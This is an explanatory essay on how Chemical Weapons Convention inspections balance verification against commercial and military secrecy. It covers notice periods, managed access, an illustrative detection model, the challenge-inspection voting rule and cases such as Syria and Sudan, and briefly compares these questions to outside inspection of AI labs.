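# Verifying treaty compliance when inspection threatens commercial secrets

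## What inspectors need to see and what companies need to protect

Some arms control treaties allow foreign inspectors into privately owned factories to check that a country is complying. The evidence they need is often in the same rooms and files as the owner's trade secrets, so inspectors who get that evidence may also learn things a competitor would pay for.

Consider a plant that makes pesticides in batches. Its workers load raw materials into a reactor, run the reaction, draw off the product, clean the vessel and begin on something else. Some of the phosphorus compounds in the storeroom could also go into nerve agent, and an inspector looking at the reactor cannot tell what was in it last month. The plant's records are a better guide. A simple sum does much of the work, and American companies can find it in BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, guidance from the US Commerce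 Department bureau that escorts international inspectors:

opening inventory + amount produced = transfers + closing inventory

Suppose the plant starts the year with 20 tonnes of a controlled chemical, makes 300 and records transfers of 290. It should have 30 tonnes left, so if the tanks hold only 22, someone has to account for the other 8. There may be an innocent explanation, such as waste or residue left in drums. Inspectors usually ask for selected batch records to check the summary figures.

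Those records can show that the plant is complying, but they also reveal commercial information. Transfer records point to customers. Batch sheets can show what goes into the reactor and how much product comes out, which is a large part of the recipe. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, pointed out that a plant with many products often keeps one set of records on its raw materials. A check on one controlled chemical can therefore expose products unrelated to the treaty.

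### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. States do some of this from a distance, using their own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means. These help them count large weapons in the open but are of little use for finding out what is inside a reactor.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, relies on inspectors visiting sites. The OPCW's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* commits each member state never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. Each state must also destroy any chemical weapons it already has and any factories for making them.

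The treaty applies to pesticide makers because of how it defines a chemical weapon. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities that fit that purpose. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the drafters made the definition broad to cover future poisons as well as known ones. As a result, the same drum can be lawful stock in one warehouse and a weapon in another, depending on who ordered it, how much they ordered and what they intend to make, all of which is business information.

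To make the rule workable, the treaty sorts the chemicals that need monitoring into three lists, called schedules, and adds a residual group of unlisted organic chemicals. The thresholds below are those the Office of Technology Assessment set out in 1993.

| Group | Contents | Civil use | Yearly amount above which a plant must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents such as sarin and mustard, and their final-stage precursors | Little or none | 100 grams |
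| Schedule 2 | Other potential agents and key precursors, such as thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink and a precursor of mustard | Low to moderate | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Older agents such as phosgene, and more distant precursors | High | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Most unlisted carbon compounds, apart from pure hydrocarbons and explosives | High | 200 tonnes, or 30 if the compound contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |

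The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. All member states sit in its Conference, and 41 of them at a time form an Executive Council that supervises the work. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, who may not take instructions from any government. The treaty requires the OPCW to work in the least intrusive way that achieves its purpose and to request only the data it needs.

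Earlier treaties had barely affected private companies. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles entitled Soviet inspectors to enter two contractor-run plants in the United States. A chemical weapons treaty had to cover many more companies, because a state can make chemical agents with ordinary commercial equipment, whereas nuclear weapons need a large and specialised industry. Sources disagree about how easily a commercial plant could switch to making chemical agents. The law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro warned clients in 1997, in an advisory published as FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, that conversion could be quick. The Office of Technology Assessment had judged it "feasible but not trivial", which seems the safer reading. The agency estimated in 1993 that at least 10,000 American plants made enough unlisted organic chemicals to fall under the treaty. The law firm,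 citing the government, gave a figure of about 3,000 manufacturers.

Verification starts with a declaration, a party's own report of its relevant sites and activities. Companies report to their government, which passes a national declaration to the OPCW. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared site to check that its declaration is accurate. According to the OPCW's *Three Types of Inspections*, these visits are cooperative, not investigative. By June 2014, inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. A state that suspects a violation can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another state, declared or not.

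### How much an inspector has to know

The amount of business information at risk depends heavily on what the inspector needs to establish. At most industrial plants, one aim is to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present, and much of the evidence for that reveals little of commercial value. BIS suggests that companies point out the absence of armed guards, decontamination equipment, blast protection, or medical facilities ready to treat nerve agent casualties. Their presence isn't conclusive, since many honest plants have some of these features for safety or security reasons. A laboratory test can also help, and the inspected party may ask that the results show only whether a controlled chemical is present.

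Proving that nobody has diverted a legitimate chemical is harder on the company, because inspectors need to know a quantity. At Schedule 2 plants, they ask for a material balance, the sum shown above, for the three previous years and the current year to date. At Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals, spot checks of production logs or utility reports should be enough.

The briefing at the start of an inspection can cover the production process in detail. OPCW guidance for Schedule 2 plants suggests including reaction schemes, process diagrams, the materials the equipment is made of, and whether the plant serves one product or several. Inspectors have good reason to want these details, since a plant's equipment limits what it can make. The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless held that inspectors can rule out weapons production without learning the details of a proprietary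 process. This is the main reason to think inspectors' and companies' interests can be reconciled, though it applies better to a yes-or-no question about a chemical than to a gap in the plant's material accounts.

### What makes information a trade secret

By 1993, about half of the American states had adopted a model law that defines a trade secret as any information that took at least some investment to produce and gives its holder an advantage because competitors do not know it. The holder must also take concrete steps to keep it confidential. A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish the invention in exchange for a temporary monopoly.

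Chemical companies often prefer secrecy to patents. Much of their know-how improves on a known process and may not qualify for a patent. A published patent can also help a rival design something similar, and some countries enforce patents poorly. But the law does not protect a secret that a competitor discovers independently. An owner who suspects theft has to prove it, and the first warning is often a cheaper rival product.

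The wider term, confidential business information, also covers costs, suppliers, customers and marketing plans. Some of the most valuable information looks trivial to an outsider, such as the order in which chemicals enter a reactor or a slight change of temperature at one step. An instrument panel may display the temperature. Labels on containers can show a raw material's purity and supplier, and residue on a valve may contain traces of other products made in the same equipment.

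A trial inspection at Monsanto's plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested how much proprietary information an inspector could gather. The team included a company chemical engineer who did not know the site and whose task was to collect as much of this information as possible. By looking around and auditing records, the engineer deduced enough about the process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment reasonably thought this might be a worst case, since the engineer had two and a half days for spying, no inspection duties and looser supervision than the rest of the team.

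The agency concluded that treaty inspections might add only marginally to industrial espionage, because bribing or hiring an employee would almost certainly be easier than planting an inspector. It also had a small survey, in which eight of the 11 chemical companies that answered reported attempts to take proprietary information. Current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of the incidents. Victims may have been more likely to reply, so the figures are a weak guide to how common theft is. The argument about bribery also covers only planned spying, and does less to address the concern that an inspector might come across something valuable by chance and sell it, or talk too freely to colleagues.

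### Who loses from a leak

If an inspection exposes a commercial secret, it most obviously harms the company, whose loss is mostly financial. A small firm that depends on one specialised process could lose its whole business.

An inspection that threatens commercial secrets can also expose a state's military secrets, particularly if it is a challenge inspection of a defence site. Ettore Greco, an analyst in Rome who followed the treaty negotiations, distinguished the two concerns in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991). He observed that worries about national security were becoming more prominent after a period in the background. The Office of Technology Assessment called the protection of security information a much greater problem in the talks than commercial secrecy. The interests of companies and governments can also conflict.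 Industry associations proposed routine inspections across a very wide range of chemical plants. American negotiators first favoured the idea, then narrowed it to exclude sensitive military facilities.

An inspection can harm the public if it spreads knowledge of how to make weapons. OPCW inspectors come from dozens of countries, and know-how that a pesticide company uses to make money could be useful to a weapons programme. American export law already reflected this concern in 1993. The government had to issue an export licence before certain foreign nationals could inspect a US chemical plant, and this could take six months. That delay would make short-notice inspections impossible, so Congress would have to exempt OPCW inspectors. A company's own precautions may not cover this risk well, since dangerous information can have little value to a competitor.

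### What surprise does to each side

A violator can use warning time to move material, clean equipment or alter records. Pillsbury Madison & Sutro told its clients that challenge inspections come at short notice to keep staff at a suspect plant from eliminating the evidence. The OPCW has to give only 12 hours' warning before a challenge team arrives in the country. For routine industry inspections, the minimum ranges from 24 to 120 hours and is shortest for the most dangerous chemicals.

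An honest company also wants those hours to prepare. It may need to cover labels, switch off computers, shroud novel equipment, remove unrelated documents and plan a route that avoids sensitive areas. But inspectors can't tell by looking at a shroud whether it hides an invention or a violation. The treaty therefore provides for managed access, rules that let the inspected party shield sensitive things while still giving inspectors enough to determine whether the party is complying.

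A company can do some of its preparation long before it receives notice of an inspection, by training escorts, listing its secrets, and keeping records of controlled chemicals separate from the rest. This protects the company without giving a violator extra time after notice. But preparation costs money, and the chance of a challenge inspection at any particular plant is low, so many firms may reasonably put it off. Small firms are the most likely to be unprepared. The United States had roughly 230 custom chemical makers in 1993, generally with fewer than 100 employees, many of whom did several jobs. The government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the treaty early that year, and 110 took part.

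### The same question at AI companies

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, face a version of this problem. In late 2026, the terms for outsiders to enter the labs and examine their systems were still under negotiation. A lab can use the same computers and staff for harmless or dangerous work, much as the pesticide plant can with its reactor, and an outsider who sees only the finished product learns little about the work inside. The internal records and systems that could reveal it may also expose the lab's methods or the model itself. Disclosure could again harm the company, a state with military uses for the technology, and the public, if a leak puts a dangerous capability into more hands. The labs have no counterpart to the Chemical Weapons Convention, with agreed declarations and an international inspectorate to check them.

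## Setting the notice period and the depth of access

An inspection agreement must set how much warning the inspected party gets and how far inside the inspectors may go. Short notice and deep access make cheating harder to hide, but they also put more secrets at risk. Two political scientists have argued that this risk is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

### Why a deal can fail when both sides want one

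States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. In principle, two rivals could negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the money. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find it incomplete, because a state can show that it isn't arming by letting the other side inspect. Enough inspectors in enough places would detect cheating at once.

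They argue that the obstacle is the monitoring itself. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal needs a minimum level of openness so that monitoring can deter cheating. It also needs a maximum, so that the monitoring state doesn't learn so much else that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal can work.

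The minimum depends on how a potential cheat weighs the odds. Leaving aside a discount for later payoffs, a state has no reason to cheat in secret if:

chance of exposure × value of keeping the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from the new weapons − cost of trying

Better monitoring makes secret arming more likely to be caught, so a state that could arm quickly, or would gain a lot by arming, needs closer monitoring. A limit of zero nuclear weapons takes more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs would shift the balance of power much further if other states had none.

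One surprising result is that a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat. The severity of the problem depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what other secrets they would find in the same place.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without any inspections, since spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship under construction. Land and air forces were harder to check because conscripts could expand an army quickly and a factory for civil aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections would have helped, and the Allies had used them in Germany after the First World War. But Britain resisted them because the Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had dwindled, and the powers never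 agreed on limits for land and air forces.

Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it easier to count missiles from a distance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower access.

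The third case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still would not give inspectors full access. It obstructed them mostly at presidential palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so opening those sites might have got him killed.

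The interwar evidence is the most convincing, because British officials recorded their reasons in internal papers. Iraq is a weaker case. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the security risk, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. Yet they also report that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which would be a reason to refuse permanent inspections. They calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how large the races were, but not how much of the spending better inspection terms could have prevented.

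A claim of secrecy can also cover up waste and incompetence. Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to missile inspections partly because they decided their own military was hiding these more than real strengths. A company that calls a room too sensitive to enter could be doing the same.

### When the secret is commercial

Military secrets are dangerous to reveal because the other party to the deal can use them to win a war. A leaked trade secret mostly costs its owner money, a loss that a government can weigh against the value of the treaty and could compensate. Coe and Vaynman accept that inspections could in theory cost so much that a deal isn't worth having, though they suspect this is rare. Commercial leaks are closer to that kind of cost than to a military weakness, so they make deeper access more expensive, whereas the risk of exposing a military secret might rule it out.

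However, the state signs the treaty, while the company bears most of the loss if an inspection exposes its secrets. A government may accept a risk that would ruin a small firm, and the firm's main recourse is to lobby.

One remedy Coe and Vaynman suggest is an independent inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. It works only if both sides trust it to report cheating and to keep spies out. The OPCW is one such body. A pesticide maker may worry that an inspector will leak its secrets to a competitor, but it has less to lose from a leak than Saddam Hussein did.

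### Telling military from civilian use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two properties to find which make the problem worst. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether both uses share a development path, how users deploy it and how fast it can switch from one use to the other. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

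Inspectors need to see more when a technology's uses look alike, and what they see is likely to expose other secrets if the technology is widespread. The table gives examples of what happened in each combination.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft and artillery: treaties that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
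| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since 1970, spacecraft: no limits on building the weapons |

Spacecraft are the best test because they changed category. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and states agreed to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty without verification provisions. By the 1970s, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. Poor relations between the superpowers may have contributed, but the same governments signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987.

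Chemicals are harder to place in this scheme. Vaynman and Volpe note that the nerve agent sarin and the common industrial compound ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Armies kept chemical weapons in specialist units, which counts as narrow use, but almost every civilian industry uses chemicals. Vaynman and Volpe classify chemicals by their military use and count the Chemical Weapons Convention as strong support for their theory. Classified by civilian use, chemicals would belong with drones and cyber weapons, for which the theory predicts that talks will fail.

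They made this choice because they assume that governments care most about military secrets and almost as much about economic power. The treaty at least shows that fear for trade secrets need not prevent intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe credit managed access and an industry that already dealt with government inspectors at home and helped write the procedures. Nuclear inspections raised a similar worry. West German officials warned in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

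Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to be as hard to control as drones and cyber weapons, because military and civilian systems will look alike and states will not want to expose algorithms they use in many other products. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess. Their forecast assumes that inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings, so a way to check the system without that access would weaken their argument.

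### A model of notice and access

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are made up. Suppose that evidence of a violation is on the site when notice arrives. The chance that one visit detects it is:

p = exp(−t/T) × a × d

Here t is the notice period and T is how long evidence lasts. More exactly, the chance that the evidence survives falls to about 37 percent after T hours. The share of the site that inspectors can reach is a, and d is the chance that they recognise evidence when they see it. Over n independent visits, the chance of at least one detection is:

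P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Let T be 72 hours, a 0.8, d 0.5 and n 3. With 12 hours' notice, the evidence has an 85 percent chance of surviving, so p is about 0.34 and three visits have a 71 percent chance of detecting it. With 120 hours' notice, the evidence has a 19 percent chance of surviving, and the chance of detecting it in three visits drops to 21 percent.

Let G be what a violator gains if nobody finds out and F what it loses if someone does. Cheating leaves the violator worse off on average if P × F is greater than (1 − P) × G, that is, if the probability of detection, P, exceeds G/(G + F). If the gain and the penalty are equal, inspectors need a better than even chance of detecting a violation. The last column below shows how much of the site they must reach to have a 50 percent chance.

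| Notice | Detection over three visits, with 80% of the site open | Share of the site needed for 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 77% | 42% |
| 12 hours | 71% | 49% |
| 24 hours | 64% | 58% |
| 48 hours | 50% | 80% |
| 120 hours | 21% | Out of reach: the whole site gives 26% |

Let r be the chance that a visit to the whole site leaks a secret worth L, and suppose the risk is proportional to the share of the site visited. The expected loss from n visits, each to a share a of the site, is then n × r × a × L. If r is 2 percent and L is $50 million, three visits to 80 percent of the site have an expected loss of $2.4 million.

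With 12 hours' notice, opening 49 percent of the site is just about enough to deter cheating, and an honest company's expected loss is about $1.5 million. Opening 80 percent would raise the chance of detection to 71 percent, but it would add $0.9 million to that expected loss without improving deterrence, because a violator would already have no reason to cheat at 49 percent.

Nobody knows G and F precisely, so inspectors will want a margin. But each further part of the site they see improves detection by less. At 12 hours' notice, access to the first tenth of the site adds 12 percentage points of detection and access to the last tenth adds fewer than five, while each adds $0.3 million to the expected loss. The last tenth probably costs more than that, since a company will open its most sensitive rooms last.

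Shorter notice can also protect secrets, because inspectors who arrive sooner can deter violations while seeing less of the site. Cutting notice from 48 to 12 hours reduces the share of the site they need to see from 80 to 49 percent. But it also gives the company less time to cover sensitive items. In this example, the benefit disappears if the rush raises r from 2 percent to more than about 3.3 percent. A plant that has prepared in advance is more likely to stay below that figure.

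### Where the assumptions fail

How long evidence lasts depends on its type. A truck can take away a drum within an hour, while purchase records may sit in several offices for years. If T is 1,000 hours instead of 72, even 120 hours' notice leaves a 73 percent chance of detection. The assumption of smooth decay is also too simple, since a violator who gets warning may do most of the cleaning on the first day.

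The visits may not be independent either. If the same fifth of the site stays closed every time, inspectors will never find evidence stored there. The chance of detection over three visits at 12 hours' notice is then 65 percent instead of 71, and more visits cannot raise it above 80 percent. Inspectors would do better to vary which areas they ask to see.

Three visits can also take most of a decade, by which time a violator might have finished. A Schedule 2 site in the UK receives a visit every three to four years on average, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from UKNA, the British government office that escorts inspectors.

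The model omits false alarms and assumes that detected violations are punished. Frequent false alarms would weaken deterrence, because a party that expects to be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. F may also be small even when inspectors find evidence of a violation, if other states dispute that evidence or prefer to avoid a quarrel.

### The notice periods in actual treaties

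The table shows the minimum notice for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access to a state's nuclear activities.

| Inspection | Minimum notice | Notice runs until inspectors reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical: Schedule 1 site | 24 hours | The country's point of entry |
| Chemical: Schedule 2 site | 48 hours | The plant site |
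| Chemical: Schedule 3 site | 120 hours | The plant site |
| Chemical: other organic chemicals | 120 hours | The plant site |
| Chemical: challenge inspection | 12 hours | The country's point of entry |
| Nuclear: Additional Protocol, general rule | 24 hours | The location |
| Nuclear: Additional Protocol, when inspectors are already visiting the site | 2 hours | The location |

The last column matters as much as the hours, because the 24 hours' notice for a Schedule 1 site ends when the team arrives at the airport. The host then has up to 12 hours to bring the team to the plant, so the site may get 36 hours' warning, not much less than a Schedule 2 plant. National rules can add detail, as the American Code of Federal Regulations (2015) does by listing 72 hours for the first inspection of a Schedule 1 site and 24 for later ones.

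The gap is much wider in a challenge inspection. The treaty's verification rules, in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, let the inspected state keep the inspection team out for up to 108 hours after it lands. With the 12 hours' notice, that makes 120 hours, the same as for an ordinary organic chemicals plant. But within 12 hours of the team's landing, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. In the model, t is then closer to 24 hours for drums that must leave by truck and closer to 120 for papers that someone can shred indoors.

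Routine notice periods vary partly because some chemicals are more dangerous than others, and probably also because some plants are better prepared for inspection. A Schedule 2 plant normally has a facility agreement with the OPCW, which fixes the inspection procedures in advance. Plants that make other organic chemicals have no such agreement unless their government asks for one, according to Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a South African copy of the treaty text. Their managers may have to decide what to show and what to cover after they receive notice. Inspectors at these plants also rely on production logs and fixed equipment, which are harder to remove in five days than a few drums.

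Long notice is therefore normal in industry. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, counted 383 inspections up to June 2024. Of these, 268 were at Schedule 3 or other organic chemical sites, which get at least 120 hours' notice.

The OPCW regains some surprise by making its inspections hard to predict. It must select Schedule 3 sites at random, weighted by factors such as geography, and time its visits to Schedule 2 sites so that nobody can predict the exact dates. But the FAS text shows that no Schedule 2 site may receive more than two routine inspections in a calendar year, which reduces the surprise. If a plant has had both by June, its operator knows that only a challenge inspection can bring inspectors back before January.

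Nuclear inspectors can ask for access at two hours' notice because they are already on the site. Their hosts have escorts in place, and a violator has little time to clear out the building next door. Vaynman and Volpe's argument suggests that states tolerate this because nuclear plants tend to stand apart from other military and industrial work, so an inspector who enters one more building learns little about anything else. Operators of some uranium enrichment plants even accept unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls.

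## Requesting a challenge inspection and deciding whether it may go ahead

A state secretly making nerve agent will probably do so at an undeclared site, where routine inspectors do not go. A challenge inspection can reach such a site, and other members can block it only with an unusually large majority. States have had the right to demand one since 1997, but there is no public record of any state using it.

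### How the negotiators reached the rule

In April 1984 the United States presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. The draft called for inspections of suspect sites "anytime, anywhere". American officials feared that without them the Soviet Union could sign the treaty and keep a hidden stockpile. The Soviets had long treated foreign inspectors as potential spies, and few people expected them to agree.

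In 1986 British diplomats proposed a compromise under which a challenged state could, in exceptional cases, keep inspectors out of a sensitive place if it found another way to settle the concern. But in August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted inspections with no right of refusal. The United States now had to take seriously the prospect of inspectors at its own weapons laboratories and intelligence sites. It had already reconsidered missile inspections for similar reasons. In July 1991, with British, Australian and Japanese support, the United States proposed weaker terms that gave the inspected state more time and more say over what inspectors saw.

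Britain had also proposed a milder kind of visit, the "ad hoc" inspection, in 1989, according to Masahiko Asada's *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Any state could have sent inspectors to any civil or military site, without accusing anyone of a violation, to check whether the site contained anything that the treaty banned or that the host state should have declared. Developing countries objected that this was too close to a challenge inspection and would bring more inspectors to their factories. Former negotiators told Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, that part of the idea survived in the rules for routine visits to plants making unlisted organic chemicals.

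The 1992 text kept the principle that a state may not refuse a challenge inspection. It protects secrets through the way the visit is conducted, with a delay before entry and managed access. At American insistence, it also lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches when deciding how much access to give.

The negotiators also disagreed about who should judge the result. According to Asada, the United States strongly opposed letting the OPCW's members rule on whether a violation had occurred. The treaty is vague on this point. It requires the Executive Council to review the inspectors' final report and "address" any concern about non-compliance.

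### Asking for an explanation

Article IX of the treaty offers gentler options than an inspection. A state with a concern can ask the suspected state for an explanation, either directly or through the Council. Trapp (2019), a chemist who advised the negotiators and then spent 13 years at the OPCW, explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the Council may also set up a group of experts to examine the available information. The suspected state can itself ask the Council to help clear up the matter.

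Members disagree about whether an accuser must consult before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must exhaust every form of consultation first. The text says only that states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve a concern by talking, and that this does not affect the right to an inspection. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that consultation is optional, noting that an earlier draft said "shall". Asada reads the clause the same way. This is the better reading, because compulsory talks would give a violator weeks of warning and make the inspection's short notice period pointless.

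### Making the request

The accusing state sends its request to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. It must contain:

- the state to be inspected and the point of entry, usually an international airport
- the size and type of the site
- the suspected violation, including the treaty provisions concerned and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion
- the name of the observer whom the accusing state will send with the inspectors

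The accuser must also specify the location, with map coordinates to the nearest second if possible. It can delay doing so, provided the inspected state still gets its 12 hours' notice.

A state can request or receive any number of inspections. A request can cover any place under another member's jurisdiction or control, including its military bases abroad. But a host country that has not joined the treaty can keep inspectors out of a base on its territory. The state that runs the base then has to show that it took all necessary measures to get them in.

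### The vote to stop an inspection

The Council can block the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members find the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. The Council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. The inspection goes ahead if 11 members vote against blocking it, abstain or are absent.

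*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop that simulated a request to inspect a fictional country. In the exercise, the United States delivered its request in The Hague at 7:45 on a Monday morning. The Council met at one o'clock, heard from the Director-General and the leader of the inspection team, and had until 7:45 that evening to vote. Too few members wanted to stop the inspection, so preparations continued.

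Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Excluding them doesn't make a request easier to stop, because the majority required to stop it is a share of all 41 members. A member that cannot vote therefore has the same effect as one that abstains.

A rule that required a vote in favour would work very differently. Suppose 12 members support an inspection, 15 oppose it and 14 would rather not take sides. The table compares the treaty's rule with two alternatives, one of which uses the two-thirds majority the Council needs for its other substantive decisions.

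| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 12 for, 15 against and 14 abstaining | Smallest group that can decide the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters vote to stop (the treaty) | 31 against | Inspection goes ahead | 11 members can save it |
| Two-thirds vote to proceed | 28 in favour | No inspection | 14 members can block it |
| Simple majority of all members to proceed | 21 in favour | No inspection | 21 members can block it |

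The main difference is that governments that stay silent to avoid a quarrel help the accuser under the treaty's rule but would help the accused under the alternatives. This probably matters a great deal at the OPCW. Trapp writes that for about 15 years the Council took nearly all its decisions by consensus and put off those on which its members could not agree. Such a Council would rarely have approved a challenge inspection within 12 hours.

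The treaty's rule also makes members argue about whether the request is an abuse, and the accused state's supporters have to make that case. If members had to approve an inspection, they would instead argue about whether the evidence of a violation was good enough.

### Safeguards against abuse

Because requests are so hard to stop, honest states need some protection. Besides the emergency vote, the main safeguard is that the Council can examine afterwards whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and should pay some of the cost. The accuser must also put its reasons in writing, which makes a baseless accusation embarrassing.

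These safeguards are fairly weak. Twelve hours is enough to spot a request that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, but not to test an intelligence report. A rich state that wanted to see inside a foreign laboratory might be willing to pay the bill. An honest state therefore has to rely mostly on managed access to protect its secrets once the inspectors arrive. In 2000, Indian officials warned against making these inspections routine before members had dealt with the potential for abuse, and compared an inspection to entering someone else's house.

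### Twenty-nine years without a request

In 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year, according to Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist writing in the same volume as Asada. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) reported that there had been none since the treaty took effect. The public record up to the end of November 2026 shows no request since then, even though governments were accusing both Russia and Sudan of using chemical weapons.

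In 2000 the United States said that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent. At a review conference in 2003 it accused Iran of stockpiling blister, blood and choking agents and of having made some nerve agent. Iran denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty. John Bolton, the American official responsible for arms control, had called challenge inspections a "flexible and indispensable tool" in 2002, but the United States never requested one in Iran.

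Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Reports of further attacks began the next year. After a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites, including a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus.

Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, argues that the allies should have requested a challenge inspection at Barzah instead of striking it. They could have supplied the site's coordinates, since they knew enough to aim 76 missiles at it. At least 12 Council members had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, so Syria's supporters could not have found the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection. The OPCW was already visiting Barzah twice a year and had found nothing wrong. But Syria had more than five weeks'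 warning before the first visit, in 2017, and inspectors did not see every area.

The legal argument is convincing, but Barzah would have been an awkward test. Greengarden suspects that Syria kept chlorine there. Because chlorine has many lawful uses, finding some would have proved little without evidence linking it to an attack. Greengarden also accepts that Syria might have refused to let the team in.

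After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Syria had declared 26 sites. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that a UN official told the Security Council more than 100 others may have been involved. A challenge inspection could have reached any of these sites, but only if another government had known where to send it.

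**Russia.** Britain accuses Russia of poisoning people with Novichok nerve agents in England in 2018 and in Russia in 2020, and of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. Ukraine has not responded by asking for an inspection of a Russian site. In July 2025 it asked the OPCW to set up an independent body to collect evidence and identify those responsible, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*. Britain backed the same approach in November 2026, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, after Ukraine had published its own investigation. Russia in turn asked the OPCW to circulate what it called evidence of a Ukrainian chemical cache in an occupied village, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank.

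A challenge inspection would suit this case badly. The treaty bans riot control agents as a method of warfare but lets police use them, so a Russian depot full of tear gas could be legal. The violation is its use on the battlefield, and investigators can look for evidence of that in Ukraine without Russian permission.

**Sudan.** This case is a much better fit because the evidence points to production as well as use. The United States determined in 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024. In September 2026 *The Washington Post* described a secret programme to make and test chlorine bombs. A former senior OPCW official who examined some of the material thought it "would warrant further investigation", according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026). Sudan denies using chemical weapons.

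The United States had already demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors that July, as The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reported. Washington also rejected Sudan's national inquiry as a substitute. The treaty provides for such access through a challenge inspection, but the dispute has stayed at the clarification stage, where several states have formally asked Sudan for an explanation. In November, Britain was still calling on Sudan to finish the inquiry that the United States had rejected.

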